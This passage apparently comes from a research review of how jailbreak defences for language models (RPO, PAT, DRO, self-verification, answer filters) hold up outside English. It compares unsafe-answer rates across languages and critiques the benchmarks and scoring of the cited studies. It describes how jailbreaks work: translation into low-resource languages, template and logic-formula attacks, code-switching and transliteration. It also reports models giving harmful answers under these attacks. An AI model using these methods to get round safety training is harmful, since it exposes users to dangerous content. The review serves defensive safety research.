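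A PAT prefix found with English prompts on Vicuna nearly eliminated harmful answers to Bengali prompts on two other models. The two defences written in plain English also removed most of the harmful Bengali answers, and on GPT-4 the self-reminder came within one point of PAT. PAT's clear advantage was on Base64, which is a text encoding and not a language. These results give little support to Mo and colleagues' conjecture that PAT does well on prompts of this kind because its prefix is garbled text, which helps it transfer across languages, and not plain English.

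Even a larger advantage in Bengali would not have shown that garbling was the cause, because PAT's prefix, unlike the reminder, was also optimised by a program against attacks. The garbled string is also not neutral between languages, since the program picked each token for its effect on English prompts. A direct test would optimise a readable prefix and a garbled one on the same data, then compare them in many languages.

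Mo and colleagues do not state how many Bengali prompts they used, but every figure is a whole percentage, which would fit 100 prompts, the number they used for GCG. If so, PAT beat the example of a refusal on GPT-3.5 by three prompts. If the two defences were equally good and differed on only three prompts, all three would favour the same defence one time in four. The fall from 13 to zero is much less likely to be chance, because 13 prompts would all change in the same direction only about once in 4,000 times. So PAT very probably did reduce harmful answers to these prompts, but the test can't show that it did so better than a plain English instruction. A result of 0 out of 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

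They also don't say who or what translated the prompts. The appendix prints one Bengali example, a short question with no jailbreak text around it, so the test seems to have used translated standard queries. Neither PAT nor RPO has been tested on the harder case, a Bengali request combined with a jailbreak technique.

Mo and colleagues also don't say how they judged whether the Bengali attacks succeeded. For some of their English attacks, they counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of English phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". For others, GPT-4 rated each answer for harm from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. If they used the phrase list for Bengali, a refusal in Bengali would count as a successful attack. The undefended rate of 13% would then mean that at least 87% of GPT-3.5's answers contained one of the English phrases, which is possible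 if it mostly replied in English or if someone translated the answers first. A defence could also lower the rate just by making the model refuse in English instead of Bengali. If they used the GPT-4 rating, an answer that scored 8 or 9 for harm would count as safe.

The test has no harmless Bengali prompts, so a prefix that made GPT-3.5 refuse everything in Bengali would also have scored 0%. PAT's training guards against over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, but it uses English questions, and MT-Bench and MMLU are in English too. There are also no English results for the same requests with and without PAT, so we can't calculate the language gap or tell whether PAT narrowed it.

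The Bengali result is good evidence against the idea that a string optimised in English is bound to fail in other languages, especially as Bengali is a low-resource language, where failure might have seemed most likely. But one language isn't enough to establish that PAT works across "various languages", as Mo and colleagues' explanation assumes. Bengali was also a fairly easy case, because only 13% of prompts succeeded on GPT-3.5 and 9% on GPT-4 without any defence. If added text works by bringing out a model's existing tendency to refuse, that tendency was already strong here. A model that complies with most harmful requests in a language would be a more demanding test.

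### Evidence since 2024

RPO has no known test outside English, and PAT has none outside English and Bengali. Neither method has a known test on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Later researchers have compared defences in several languages without including either one. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026), for example, compares a new multilingual detector with 14 alternatives in ten low-resource languages. Those alternatives include the self-reminder, as well as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acting as judges of whether a prompt is safe, but not RPO or PAT.

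The closest substitute is a test of DRO, which also optimises a safety prompt but adjusts continuous numbers inside the model's input, whereas RPO and PAT replace tokens. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses DRO as a baseline for its own multilingual prompt and describes it as a monolingual method. The paper tests 100 AdvBench requests in each of five languages. On the open model OpenChat-3.5, an ordinary safety prompt gave an attack success rate of 6% in English and 46% in Greek. With DRO, the English rate fell to 2% but the Greek rate rose to 60%, close to the 64% with no safety prompt. On a Mistral model, DRO cut the rate by roughly 50 points in English, Danish and Korean, but by only 2 points in Greek.

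This shows that an optimised prompt can do very well in English and Korean but leave speakers of another language almost unprotected. In Irish, too, DRO barely improved on the ordinary safety prompt on OpenChat-3.5, with a rate of 52% instead of 54%. A test in Korean alone would have missed both failures. Atil and colleagues likewise found, across ten languages and six models, that simple defences can work but that their effectiveness depends on the language and the model. Neither study shows how RPO or PAT would have performed, but given their results, it is unsafe to assume that PAT's Bengali figures hold in other languages.

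Nothing in either algorithm requires English. A developer could translate RPO's 25 instructions, or PAT's 25 harmful prompts and 100 harmless questions, write refusals in each language and add the losses together. For RPO, translation could become another attack for the program to choose from. The search would take longer, and a string of 15 or 20 tokens might not work equally well in every language. The developer would also need to leave some languages out of the search to test whether the protection carries over to unseen ones.

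## Why has testing stayed mostly in English?

Most safety research, including the work on MART, RPO and PAT, is done mainly in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is.

### Counting the papers

They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its sister venues for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and found nearly 300. They discarded the 28% that weren't about language model safety and sorted the rest into three groups: English only, one other language, and two or more languages. If a paper didn't name its language, they looked up the datasets it used. The table combines the last two groups.

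| Year | English only | At least one other language | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Over the five years, 169 of 218 papers (78%) studied only English. The gap that Yong and colleagues describe as widening grew from 5 papers to 83, but the whole field was also growing. The English-only share was about the same in 2023 and 2024, and the earlier totals are too small to show a trend. Work on other languages therefore seems to be growing about as fast as English-only work.

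Even Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared in about a tenth as many papers as English. The imbalance was greatest in work on jailbreaking and on alignment, which covers the training methods that teach models to refuse. 50.6% of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did.

The review leaves out machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Yong and colleagues chose the ACL venues because they believed these cover more languages, so the English-only share may be higher elsewhere. Their search would also miss a jailbreak paper whose abstract mentions only "harmful" answers.

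### From AdvBench to the defence papers

To show that a new defence beats earlier ones, a team has to run the same tests. The most widely used tests derive from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests in English that Andy Zou and colleagues released in July 2023 along with the GCG attack.

In *HarmBench* (February 2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues counted at least nine incompatible test set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks and proposed a common one to replace them. HarmBench's 200 standard requests are modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition. To decide what counted as harmful, they used GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of four American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI), then wrote requests that would break those rules or the law.

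In April 2024, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues released a smaller set of 100 requests in *JailbreakBench*. They took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and the competition, and wrote the other 55 themselves. They wanted to fix faults in the existing sets, such as duplicates and requests that no text could fulfil. They mentioned translation into low-resource languages as a known attack, but did not list English-only coverage among the faults.

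One of the defences supplied with the benchmark deletes every word that isn't in an English dictionary. It would delete almost all of a Bengali prompt. A test would then record hardly any successful attacks, but a Bengali speaker with a harmless question would also get no useful answer.

Zhou and colleagues had taken the same approach in their RPO preprint by November 2024. They optimised their suffix on AdvBench instructions and reported results on JailbreakBench and HarmBench, using the attacks supplied with each. Mo and colleagues tested PAT on AdvBench, which they call "one of the most prevailing benchmark datasets".

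*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, September 2026) compared 15 defences on JailbreakBench's 100 requests. Luo and Han chose that set partly because earlier work had used it, and they cite the RPO paper as an example. Reusing test sets in this way keeps testing in English without anyone having to decide against testing in other languages, such as Bengali.

### Models, judges, markets and reviewers

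The models used in these tests also work best in English. Chao and colleagues suggest that new attacks include prompts for Vicuna and Llama 2, so that they can be compared directly with older ones. Luo and Han still ran their main defence tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 in 2026, partly because attacks on these models succeed often enough to show a defence's effect. Llama 2 often gives invalid answers outside English, so testing a defence on it in Bengali would reveal little. This is a weaker excuse now that most leading models handle many languages.

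A test also needs a judge that people have checked. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 as a judge and compared its verdicts with labels assigned by hand. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 attack prompts and answers, then used the labels to help choose among six possible judges. Later teams can reuse this work in English with almost no effort, but a team that wants to test in Yoruba has to start again. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), it will find few red-teamers, too little labelled text to train a classifier, and model judges that are unreliable in languages they handle poorly.

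The cost and scarcity of native annotators are obstacles to testing in other languages. Atil and colleagues, for example, couldn't find a Swahili annotator. But these obstacles can't explain why testing in Chinese is so far behind testing in English. Mo and colleagues work at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, yet they ran their main experiments on English benchmarks. The need to report on established benchmarks explains that choice better than a shortage of Chinese speakers. Cost doesn't rule out a rough first test either, because machine translation is cheap and made little difference in Deng and colleagues' comparison.

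Developers may concentrate their safety testing on their main markets. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 highly ranked models with published system reports. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. This evidence is indirect, because Yong and colleagues did not compare the languages with sales or usage, and developers may run tests that they don't publish. For open models, the developer's market is also a poor guide to who needs protection. For example, other people have adapted Llama 3 for Indonesian, which its red-teaming did not cover.

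The evidence about reviewers is the weakest. Half of the English-only papers passed review without naming their language, which suggests that reviewers treat English as the default. Yong and colleagues also found that 25% of papers on a single non-English language appeared in workshops, compared with 17% of English-only papers, and infer that such work faces a higher barrier at the main conferences. However, there were at most 49 papers on a single non-English language, so the difference amounts to four papers at most. Yong and colleagues also suspect that reviewers prefer broad multilingual studies to work on one language other than English, but had no rejected papers to check this against.

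Researchers' habits may matter as much. Yong and colleagues point to "square-one bias", an earlier finding that researchers who look beyond accuracy tend to address only one other concern at a time, such as safety or additional languages. Researchers testing a new defence are already addressing safety, so they may not test it in other languages.

### The case for testing in English first

English is a sensible place to start. Most attacks are developed in English, so testing in it exposes a defence to the widest range of them. English can also be a harder test than other languages. Atil and colleagues ranked ten languages across six models and found English the safest for standard queries but the least safe under a jailbreak that rewrites requests as logical formulas. If a defence fails in English, there may be little point in paying for translations.

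Comparability is also a strong argument for a common test set. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the length of the answers a model could write shifted some attack success rates by up to 30%. Published figures would be even harder to compare if every team also chose its own languages and translators. But a common set can include several languages. Deng and colleagues' MultiJail, for example, has the same requests in ten.

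Yong and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to avoid toxic or biased text can transfer between languages, but that training it to refuse transfers less effectively. Testing only in English is therefore not enough for a defence that works by strengthening refusal, because its effect may not carry over to other languages.

The evidence needed to rely on English tests depends on how the results will be used. A researcher comparing two defences needs evidence, across many defences and models, that those that reduce successful attacks most in English also do so in other languages.

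A developer releasing a model needs a limit on how much worse the protection could be. For every supported language,

defended attack success rate in that language ≤ defended rate in English + *m*

where *m* is a margin that the developer has set in advance and is prepared to accept. The limit would have to hold for standard queries and for jailbreaks, and researchers would need to confirm it on models and languages that they had not used to estimate it. They would also have to check for over-refusal in each language.

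The existing evidence falls well short of this. Only one of the safety methods that Atil and colleagues reviewed had been tested outside English. In their rankings, the safest language under standard queries was not the safest under attack, so a margin estimated from standard queries might not hold under attack. The ranking of defences can also reverse between languages. In Li and colleagues' tests on OpenChat-3.5, DRO did better than an ordinary safety prompt in English but worse in Greek.

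### Multilingual benchmarks in 2026

A lack of test sets is no longer a good reason to test mostly in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) sorts multilingual safety benchmarks by where their prompts come from. MultiJail and XSafety are translated from English, and XSafety has about 28,000 prompts across ten languages. For the Aya Red-teaming dataset, people wrote harmful prompts directly in eight languages and marked each harm as global or local. LinguaSafe mixes translated, culturally adapted and original prompts, and has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, according to *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026).

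*BabelSafe* (2026), another new benchmark, lists several more, including PolyGuardPrompts, which has 29,000 samples in 17 languages, and RTP-LX, which covers toxic text in 28. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 Indic languages spoken by more than 1.2 billion people.

A translated benchmark still tests for the harms that its English-speaking writers thought of. *XL-SafetyBench* instead defines 25 types of harm for each country, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws.

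Researchers who work on multilingual safety use these multilingual test sets. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, presents a training method and tests it on MultiJail and a second multilingual safety benchmark. Recent papers on general-purpose defences are less likely to use them. The evaluation protocol for *TERM* (2026), a new jailbreak defence, measures over-refusal and general ability on five English test sets and lists no multilingual benchmark.

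Luo and Han did include MultiJail as one of 19 attacks, grouped with methods that disguise a harmful request. They then tested defences against only the most effective attacks. MultiJail succeeded on 59% of requests, averaged over six models, while the best attack in its group succeeded on 92.5%, so they tested none of the 15 defences against MultiJail. This selection makes sense if the only concern is an attacker who will pick the strongest method available. But it leaves out people who write in Bengali because it is their language, and who need the defence to work in Bengali even if other attacks are stronger.

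These examples can't show how common such omissions are, and Yong and colleagues' count stops at 2024. Authors submitting to ACL venues can already record which languages they studied, but that information is private. Yong and colleagues recommend publishing it, which would make their count easier to repeat.

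## How much protection is lost outside English, with and without a defence?

In existing multilingual tests, models usually protect English speakers best and speakers of low-resource languages worst when given standard queries. Once an attacker adds a jailbreak, which languages are best protected depends on the attack and the model, and English is sometimes the least protected.

### The first measurements

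In 2023, Deng and colleagues put 15 harmful requests to ChatGPT in 30 languages, ten each from the high-, medium- and low-resource groups. The average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in the high-resource languages to 55% in the low-resource ones. The requests came from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and were unusually hard to refuse because their writers designed them to get past safety training.

Deng and colleagues then ran MultiJail's 315 requests on the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the attacked condition, they combined each request with the same widely shared jailbreak, which they left in English. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent.

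| Language | ChatGPT, standard query | GPT-4, standard query | ChatGPT, attacked | GPT-4, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 1.0 | 72.1 | 28.3 |
| Chinese | 2.2 | 3.5 | 81.3 | 41.9 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 2.5 | 83.2 | 44.4 |
| Vietnamese | 7.9 | 4.8 | 81.3 | 34.3 |
| Arabic | 6.0 | 3.5 | 82.5 | 29.8 |
| Korean | 9.8 | 3.8 | 80.0 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 18.1 | 5.1 | 81.9 | 46.7 |
| Bengali | 28.3 | 12.7 | 83.2 | 38.4 |
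| Swahili | 7.9 | 6.3 | 83.5 | 43.5 |
| Javanese | 8.6 | 11.4 | 71.4 | 52.4 |

Deng and colleagues concluded from the standard queries that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. On ChatGPT, this result depends heavily on Bengali. Excluding Bengali lowers the average rate of harmful responses in low-resource languages from 14.9% to 8.3%, below the medium-resource average of 11.3%. On GPT-4, low-resource languages still do worst without Bengali.

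On GPT-4, the attack widened the gap between the English rate of harmful answers and the average for the nine other languages from 5 to 12 percentage points. The ratio fell, from six times the English rate with standard queries to 1.4 times under attack. The difference in points is the better guide to risk because it measures the additional harmful answers.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested the same version of GPT-4 with all 520 AdvBench requests. They used Google Translate to translate the requests into 12 languages and the answers back into English. People then labelled each answer as harmful, refused or unclear. All figures below are percentages, and the last column leaves out the unclear answers.

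| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 75.6 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 48.8 |
| Hmong | 28.8 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86.2 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 46.6 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 14.1 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The paper's best-known result is a 79% success rate, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). No single language reached that rate. The equivalent figure was 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones.

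GPT-4 refused fewer than one in 20 requests written in Hmong. The share of harmful answers was no higher than 29% only because two-thirds of the answers were unclear. GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request into English. It also misread some requests, for example by taking a computer script for the script of a play.

Yong and colleagues also tried the jailbreak that Deng and colleagues had used. It succeeded 55.8% of the time in English, so translating a request into Zulu worked almost as well as a purpose-built jailbreak. The jailbreak drew more detailed answers than translation did, probably because GPT-4 wrote better in English. Deng and colleagues had measured a 28.3% success rate for the same jailbreak in English on the same model version, but with different requests and a different judge. Absolute rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare,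 although the two teams' figures for standard queries in Bengali, 12.7% and 13.3%, happen to agree closely.

### Ten languages, six models and two attacks

By November 2025, Atil and colleagues had run a much larger comparison, putting the 200 HarmBench and 520 AdvBench requests to six models in ten languages. They tried each request as a standard query and then with each of two attacks. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B) and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). The logic attack restates a request in formal notation. The template attack surrounds it with fixed text that discourages refusal and that its inventors had optimised against GPT-4o. These are the average unsafe rates on HarmBench across the six models, in per cent.

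| Language | Standard query | Logic attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| Spanish | 6.9 | 46.4 | 55.8 |
| German | 9.1 | 53.2 | 63.0 |
| Chinese | 8.8 | 50.7 | 69.8 |
| Arabic | 10.5 | 55.1 | 65.1 |
| Korean | 16.7 | 48.5 | 64.2 |
| Turkish | 20.8 | 50.6 | 69.5 |
| Bengali | 26.9 | 42.1 | 71.4 |
| Swahili | 24.3 | 39.3 | 67.8 |
| Telugu | 31.5 | 29.0 | 54.2 |

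With standard queries, the four high-resource languages at the top have the lowest rates and the three low-resource languages at the bottom have the highest. The logic attack roughly reverses this order. Atil and colleagues suggest that models interpret unusual input better in high-resource languages, but that their safety training doesn't cover such input.

They describe a similar reversal for the template attack, but the averages hardly show one. On average, English is among the safer languages, Bengali is the least safe and Telugu is the safest. Individual models also show opposite patterns that the averages hide. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack succeeded 95% of the time in the high-resource languages and 72% in the low-resource ones. The figures were 43% and 85% on Llama 3.1 70B, and 21% and 53% on GPT-4o. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B refused so rarely under this attack that its harmful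 answers were limited mainly by its grasp of the language. The other two models still refused often in English, but less often in Bengali.

Poor comprehension seems to have limited the logic attack on Qwen2.5-7B too. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%, the model scored 72% in English and 35% in Swahili. Under this attack, its unsafe rate was 80% in English and 12% in Swahili, lower than the 17% for standard Swahili queries. Atil and colleagues acknowledge that reporting only unsafe answers may hide some effects where many answers are invalid.

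Replacing words in the formulas with synonyms also changed GPT-4o's unsafe rate on HarmBench, by an average of 16.5 percentage points over the ten languages and by 30 points in Telugu. With the original wording, its rates ranged from 44% in Spanish to 65% in Arabic. Much of the apparent difference between languages on GPT-4o could therefore come from word choice in each translation.

The choice of request list affects results for standard queries more than for attacks. In English, GPT-4o answered 4% of HarmBench requests harmfully but only one of the 520 in AdvBench. Results also vary by topic. The models generally resisted requests for harassment but were weaker on cybercrime and misinformation.

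### Claude Sonnet 4, safest in English only when attacked

Claude Sonnet 4 fits neither the usual pattern for standard queries nor the reversal under attack. On HarmBench's standard queries, its unsafe rate was highest in English and Swahili, at 6%, and lowest in Bengali, at 1.5%. That is a gap of nine answers out of 200, too small a difference to conclude that the model was safer in Bengali.

Under the template attack, the differences were much larger. Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English, but its rate of unsafe answers was 47.5% in Swahili, 45% in Chinese, 44% in Turkish, 30.5% in German and only 13% in Bengali. Results on AdvBench were very similar, with one unsafe answer out of 520 in English and a rate of 52% in Chinese. A language's resource level would not have predicted these results, because protection was among the weakest in Chinese and among the strongest in Bengali.

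Atil and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 usually resisted the manipulation in English. In one example, it mentioned the user's attempt to obtain instructions and declined to give them in English, but gave a step-by-step answer, presented as fiction, to the same request in Turkish. Testing this attack only in English would have revealed almost no problem with the model.

The logic attack mostly failed on Sonnet 4. The unsafe rate stayed at 6% in English but rose from 4% to 19% in Spanish and from 6% to 29.5% in Swahili. Sonnet 4 often responded to the formulas by explaining how to read them or why the action was dangerous.

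### Asking a model to check its own answer

Atil and colleagues next tested self-verification, a defence that consists only of instructions in the prompt. The model writes an answer, checks it against a short list of safety rules and labels it safe or unsafe. If it labels the answer unsafe, it should return a safer version. The defence is easy to add, but it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

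The table shows unsafe rates on HarmBench under the template attack, in per cent, before and after this defence. The rates after the defence are calculated from the percentage reductions that Atil and colleagues report.

| Model | English | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 → 0.5 | 32.5 → 3 | 5 → 0.5 | 82 → 25 | 38.5 → 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 → 0 | 45 → 0 | 44 → 0.5 | 13 → 0 | 16 → 0 |
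| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5 → 84.5 | 77 → 45.5 | 92 → 89.5 | 87.5 → 84 | 81.5 → 82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 → 94 | 92 → 74 | 94.5 → 85 | 88 → 65.5 | 71 → 56 |

On GPT-4o, self-verification prevented far more harmful answers in Bengali than in English because there were more to prevent. It cut the gap in attack success between the two languages from 67 to 24.5 percentage points. But 25% of the Bengali attacks still worked, compared with 0.5% in English, so a developer who looked only at the English result would wrongly think the problem was solved.

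The best evidence that a simple defence can work across languages comes from Sonnet 4. When the model was told to review its answers, its large gaps between languages under the template attack almost disappeared, leaving at most one unsafe answer out of 200 in each of the ten languages. Since it could recognise its unsafe answers on review, its earlier failures in Chinese and Turkish can't have come from an inability to judge harm in those languages.

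A shrinking gap between languages can be misleading. Before the defence, Llama 3.1 70B's unsafe rate was 40 points higher in Bengali than in English. Afterwards the two rates were almost equal, but mainly because the English rate had risen sharply. The English rate also rose on AdvBench, from 54% to 80%, so the increase was probably not specific to one set of requests. The defence's instructions tell the model to write a full answer before reviewing it, and a model that neglects the review may give the harmful answer. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* does not test this explanation.

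Under the logic attack, English had the highest unsafe rate of the ten languages after the defence. GPT-4o's rate fell from 61% to 20% in English, from 63% to 15.5% in Bengali and from 58% to 3.5% in German. Bengali was the weakest language under the other attack, so the language that most needed further protection depended on the attack, even with the same model and defence.

Unsafe rates before and after self-verification correlated at 0.88 across models, languages and conditions. Atil and colleagues conclude that the less safe languages improve relatively more but remain less safe. This fits the overall trend, but Sonnet 4 under the template attack is a clear exception.

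### When a change of −200% is ten answers

Atil and colleagues report the effect of self-verification as a percentage of the starting rate:

improvement = 100 × (rate before − rate after) ÷ rate before

An improvement of 100% means that no unsafe answers remain, and a negative figure means that the defence increased the rate of unsafe answers. The formula exaggerates changes when the starting rate is small. Sonnet 4's result in German under the logic attack is −200%, but its unsafe answers rose only from 5 to 15 out of 200 (2.5% to 7.5%). Llama 3.1 70B's result in English under the template attack is −77.9%, although its unsafe answers rose by far more, from 95 to 169.

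The most extreme figure is −1,500%, for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench's standard queries in English. Unsafe answers rose from 3 to 48 out of 520, which is a real deterioration but still a rate of only 9%. On HarmBench, the same model's unsafe answers rose from 23 to 55 out of 200 in English but fell from 34 to 6 in Swahili. Atil and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak at following instructions to benefit in high- and medium-resource languages, but this doesn't explain the improvement in Swahili.

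Some of the AdvBench entries cannot be percentage improvements. For example, Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in German under the logic attack, yet the reported improvement is 3.7%. A rate of zero cannot fall any further, and the formula would require dividing by zero. Reporting the rates before and after the defence, along with the number of prompts, would have avoided these problems.

### Filtering the answers

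Atil and colleagues also built a filter that examines finished answers. A small multilingual model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier of one or two layers labels the answer safe or unsafe. They trained it only on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to standard queries, with invalid answers counted as unsafe, then tested it on other models and on attacks.

They judged the filter by precision (the share of flagged answers that really were unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe answers that it flagged). The F1 score combines the two:

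F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Answers tested | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard queries | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Other five models, standard queries | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| All six models, logic attack | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| All six models, template attack | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Each row shows the best-scoring version of the filter for that test. Atil and colleagues conclude that the filter generalises well to unseen attacks but poorly to other models' answers to standard queries. The scores don't support such a sharp contrast, because recall was 0.89 in both tests and the proportion of unsafe answers differed greatly. Under the template attack, about 64% of all answers were unsafe, so a filter that blocked everything would score at least 0.78. Only about 15% of the other models' answers to standard queries were unsafe, so blocking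 everything would score around 0.26, or somewhat more with invalid answers included.

A precision of 0.55 means that nearly half of the blocked answers were acceptable. Many of these may have been refusals, and blocking a refusal does little harm. The test contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure how often the filter or self-verification would block a useful answer to an ordinary user.

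The filter's accuracy also varied by language, and the best and worst languages changed between versions. On answers to the template attack, the filters did better in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili than in the other languages, so low-resource languages were not always the hardest to protect at this stage. The user's request was the only addition to the classifier's input that helped consistently.

Atil and colleagues did not test MART, RPO or PAT. Self-verification is closest to the plain English instructions used as comparisons for PAT, but it also requires the model to review its answer. Its results don't show how an optimised string or a retrained model would behave, but they suggest that PAT's low rates for standard queries in Bengali might not hold under attack.

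### Mixed languages and changed scripts

The newer benchmark *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) covers more languages and more ways of writing them. It used 385 AdvBench requests in 18 languages, including Yoruba, Zulu and Guarani, and tested ordinary translation, code-switching, transliteration into another script, and text machine-translated back and forth. The three models tested, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, are small open models that are not close to the strongest systems of 2026.

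With ordinary translation, the average jailbreak success rate against Llama rose from about 8% in five high-resource languages to nearly 80% in the lowest-resource group. In that group, the rate was about 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya, a model family built for multilingual use. For all three models, the rate rose sharply rather than gradually, between the second of four resource levels, which includes Korean and Arabic, and the third, which includes Turkish and Hindi.

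Code-switching worked at every resource level. In the lowest-resource group, it succeeded on 82% of requests in Yoruba and 85% in Zulu with Llama, and on 62% in both languages with Aya. In some languages, requests that were machine-translated several times also succeeded more often than requests translated once. For Korean on Aya, the rate rose from 14% to 51%. A tester who relies on machine translation may therefore be measuring the effect of clumsy wording as well as the effect of the language.

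Transliteration had its largest effect on languages that don't normally use the Latin alphabet. Llama's rate reached 99% for Korean and Hindi and 97% for Chinese. People often type Hindi and Arabic in Latin letters, so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests in the usual script could still answer them in this form.

Some of the transliteration results are hard to interpret. On Qwen, the result for Scottish Gaelic fell from 90% with ordinary translation to zero when the text was romanised. Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanising it should barely change the text. Such a large drop may come from a processing fault rather than better protection.

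The more serious problem is that Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer as a successful attack unless their judge classified it as a refusal. They removed incoherent answers, but their filter checked only language, characters and length, so a fluent answer to a misunderstood request would still count as a success. Under the same rule, GPT-4's attack success rate for Hmong in 2023 would have been 95% instead of 29%.

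Two papers report very different attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili. Using translated AdvBench requests and no other attack, *Minionese*, by Ifebi and colleagues, measured 96%, while Atil and colleagues measured 36%. The translations and judges differed too, but a likely reason for much of the gap is that Qwen often gave answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. The *Minionese* figures are better read as rates of failure to refuse. That paper's analysis of the models' internals also suggests that transliteration can stop a model from understanding the harmful meaning of a request. If so, some of the answers counted as successful attacks may have been harmless.

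### Has the gap narrowed on current models?

The gap between English and other widely spoken languages has very probably narrowed for standard queries on the strongest commercial models. AdvBench allows a rough comparison over time. In 2023, Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 13.3% of the requests harmfully in Bengali, 3.7% in Arabic and 1.0% in English. Two years later, Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rates in the same languages were 0.8%, 0.2% and 0.2%. Sonnet 4's rate in Bengali was also 0.8%.

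Part of this improvement may be specific to AdvBench, which developers may have used in training, and the judges also differed. On HarmBench, GPT-4o still gave unsafe answers twice as often in Bengali (8%) as in English (4%), though the difference is only eight answers. The gap is still much larger for the small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 54% of HarmBench's standard queries in Bengali, compared with 6% in English.

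Developers' own reports are consistent with this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, covers standard queries in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests overall, with minimal differences between the seven languages. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored slightly higher, at 99.27%, and almost all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances.

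None of those seven languages is in the low-resource group in any of the four studies above, so we can't tell from the result whether the model would refuse as reliably in Zulu or Hmong, where GPT-4 had been weakest. Such reports also vary in coverage from one release to the next. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for example, gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, from a shortened, English-only evaluation.

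Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes tests of the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages. These tests measure ability, not safety, but they could help show where safety tests are most needed. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high harmless response rates on single harmful requests and overall results comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8. These results describe the model as a whole, so they do not establish that the language gap has closed.

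There is much less reason for optimism when models are under attack. In 2023, GPT-4's unsafe rate under Deng and colleagues' jailbreak was 10 points higher in Bengali than in English. For GPT-4o under the template attack, the difference was 67 points. The attacks are too different to show that the gap has grown. GPT-4o had a near-perfect record on AdvBench's standard queries in Bengali, but the template attack succeeded on 92.5% of the same requests.

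## Why does safety learned in English fail to carry over?

Mismatched generalisation, the idea that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training, predicts that refusal will fail in some languages, but it doesn't explain where in the model the failure happens. Researchers have proposed two explanations. In a recognition failure, the model's internal representation of a harmful request in Yoruba, for example, is much like that of a harmless one, so nothing triggers a refusal. In an action failure, the model detects the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. Both can produce the same harmful answer, so distinguishing them requires examining the model's internals, which outsiders can do only with open models.

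### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and 3,584 activations per token in each layer. Researchers often read the activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun to answer.

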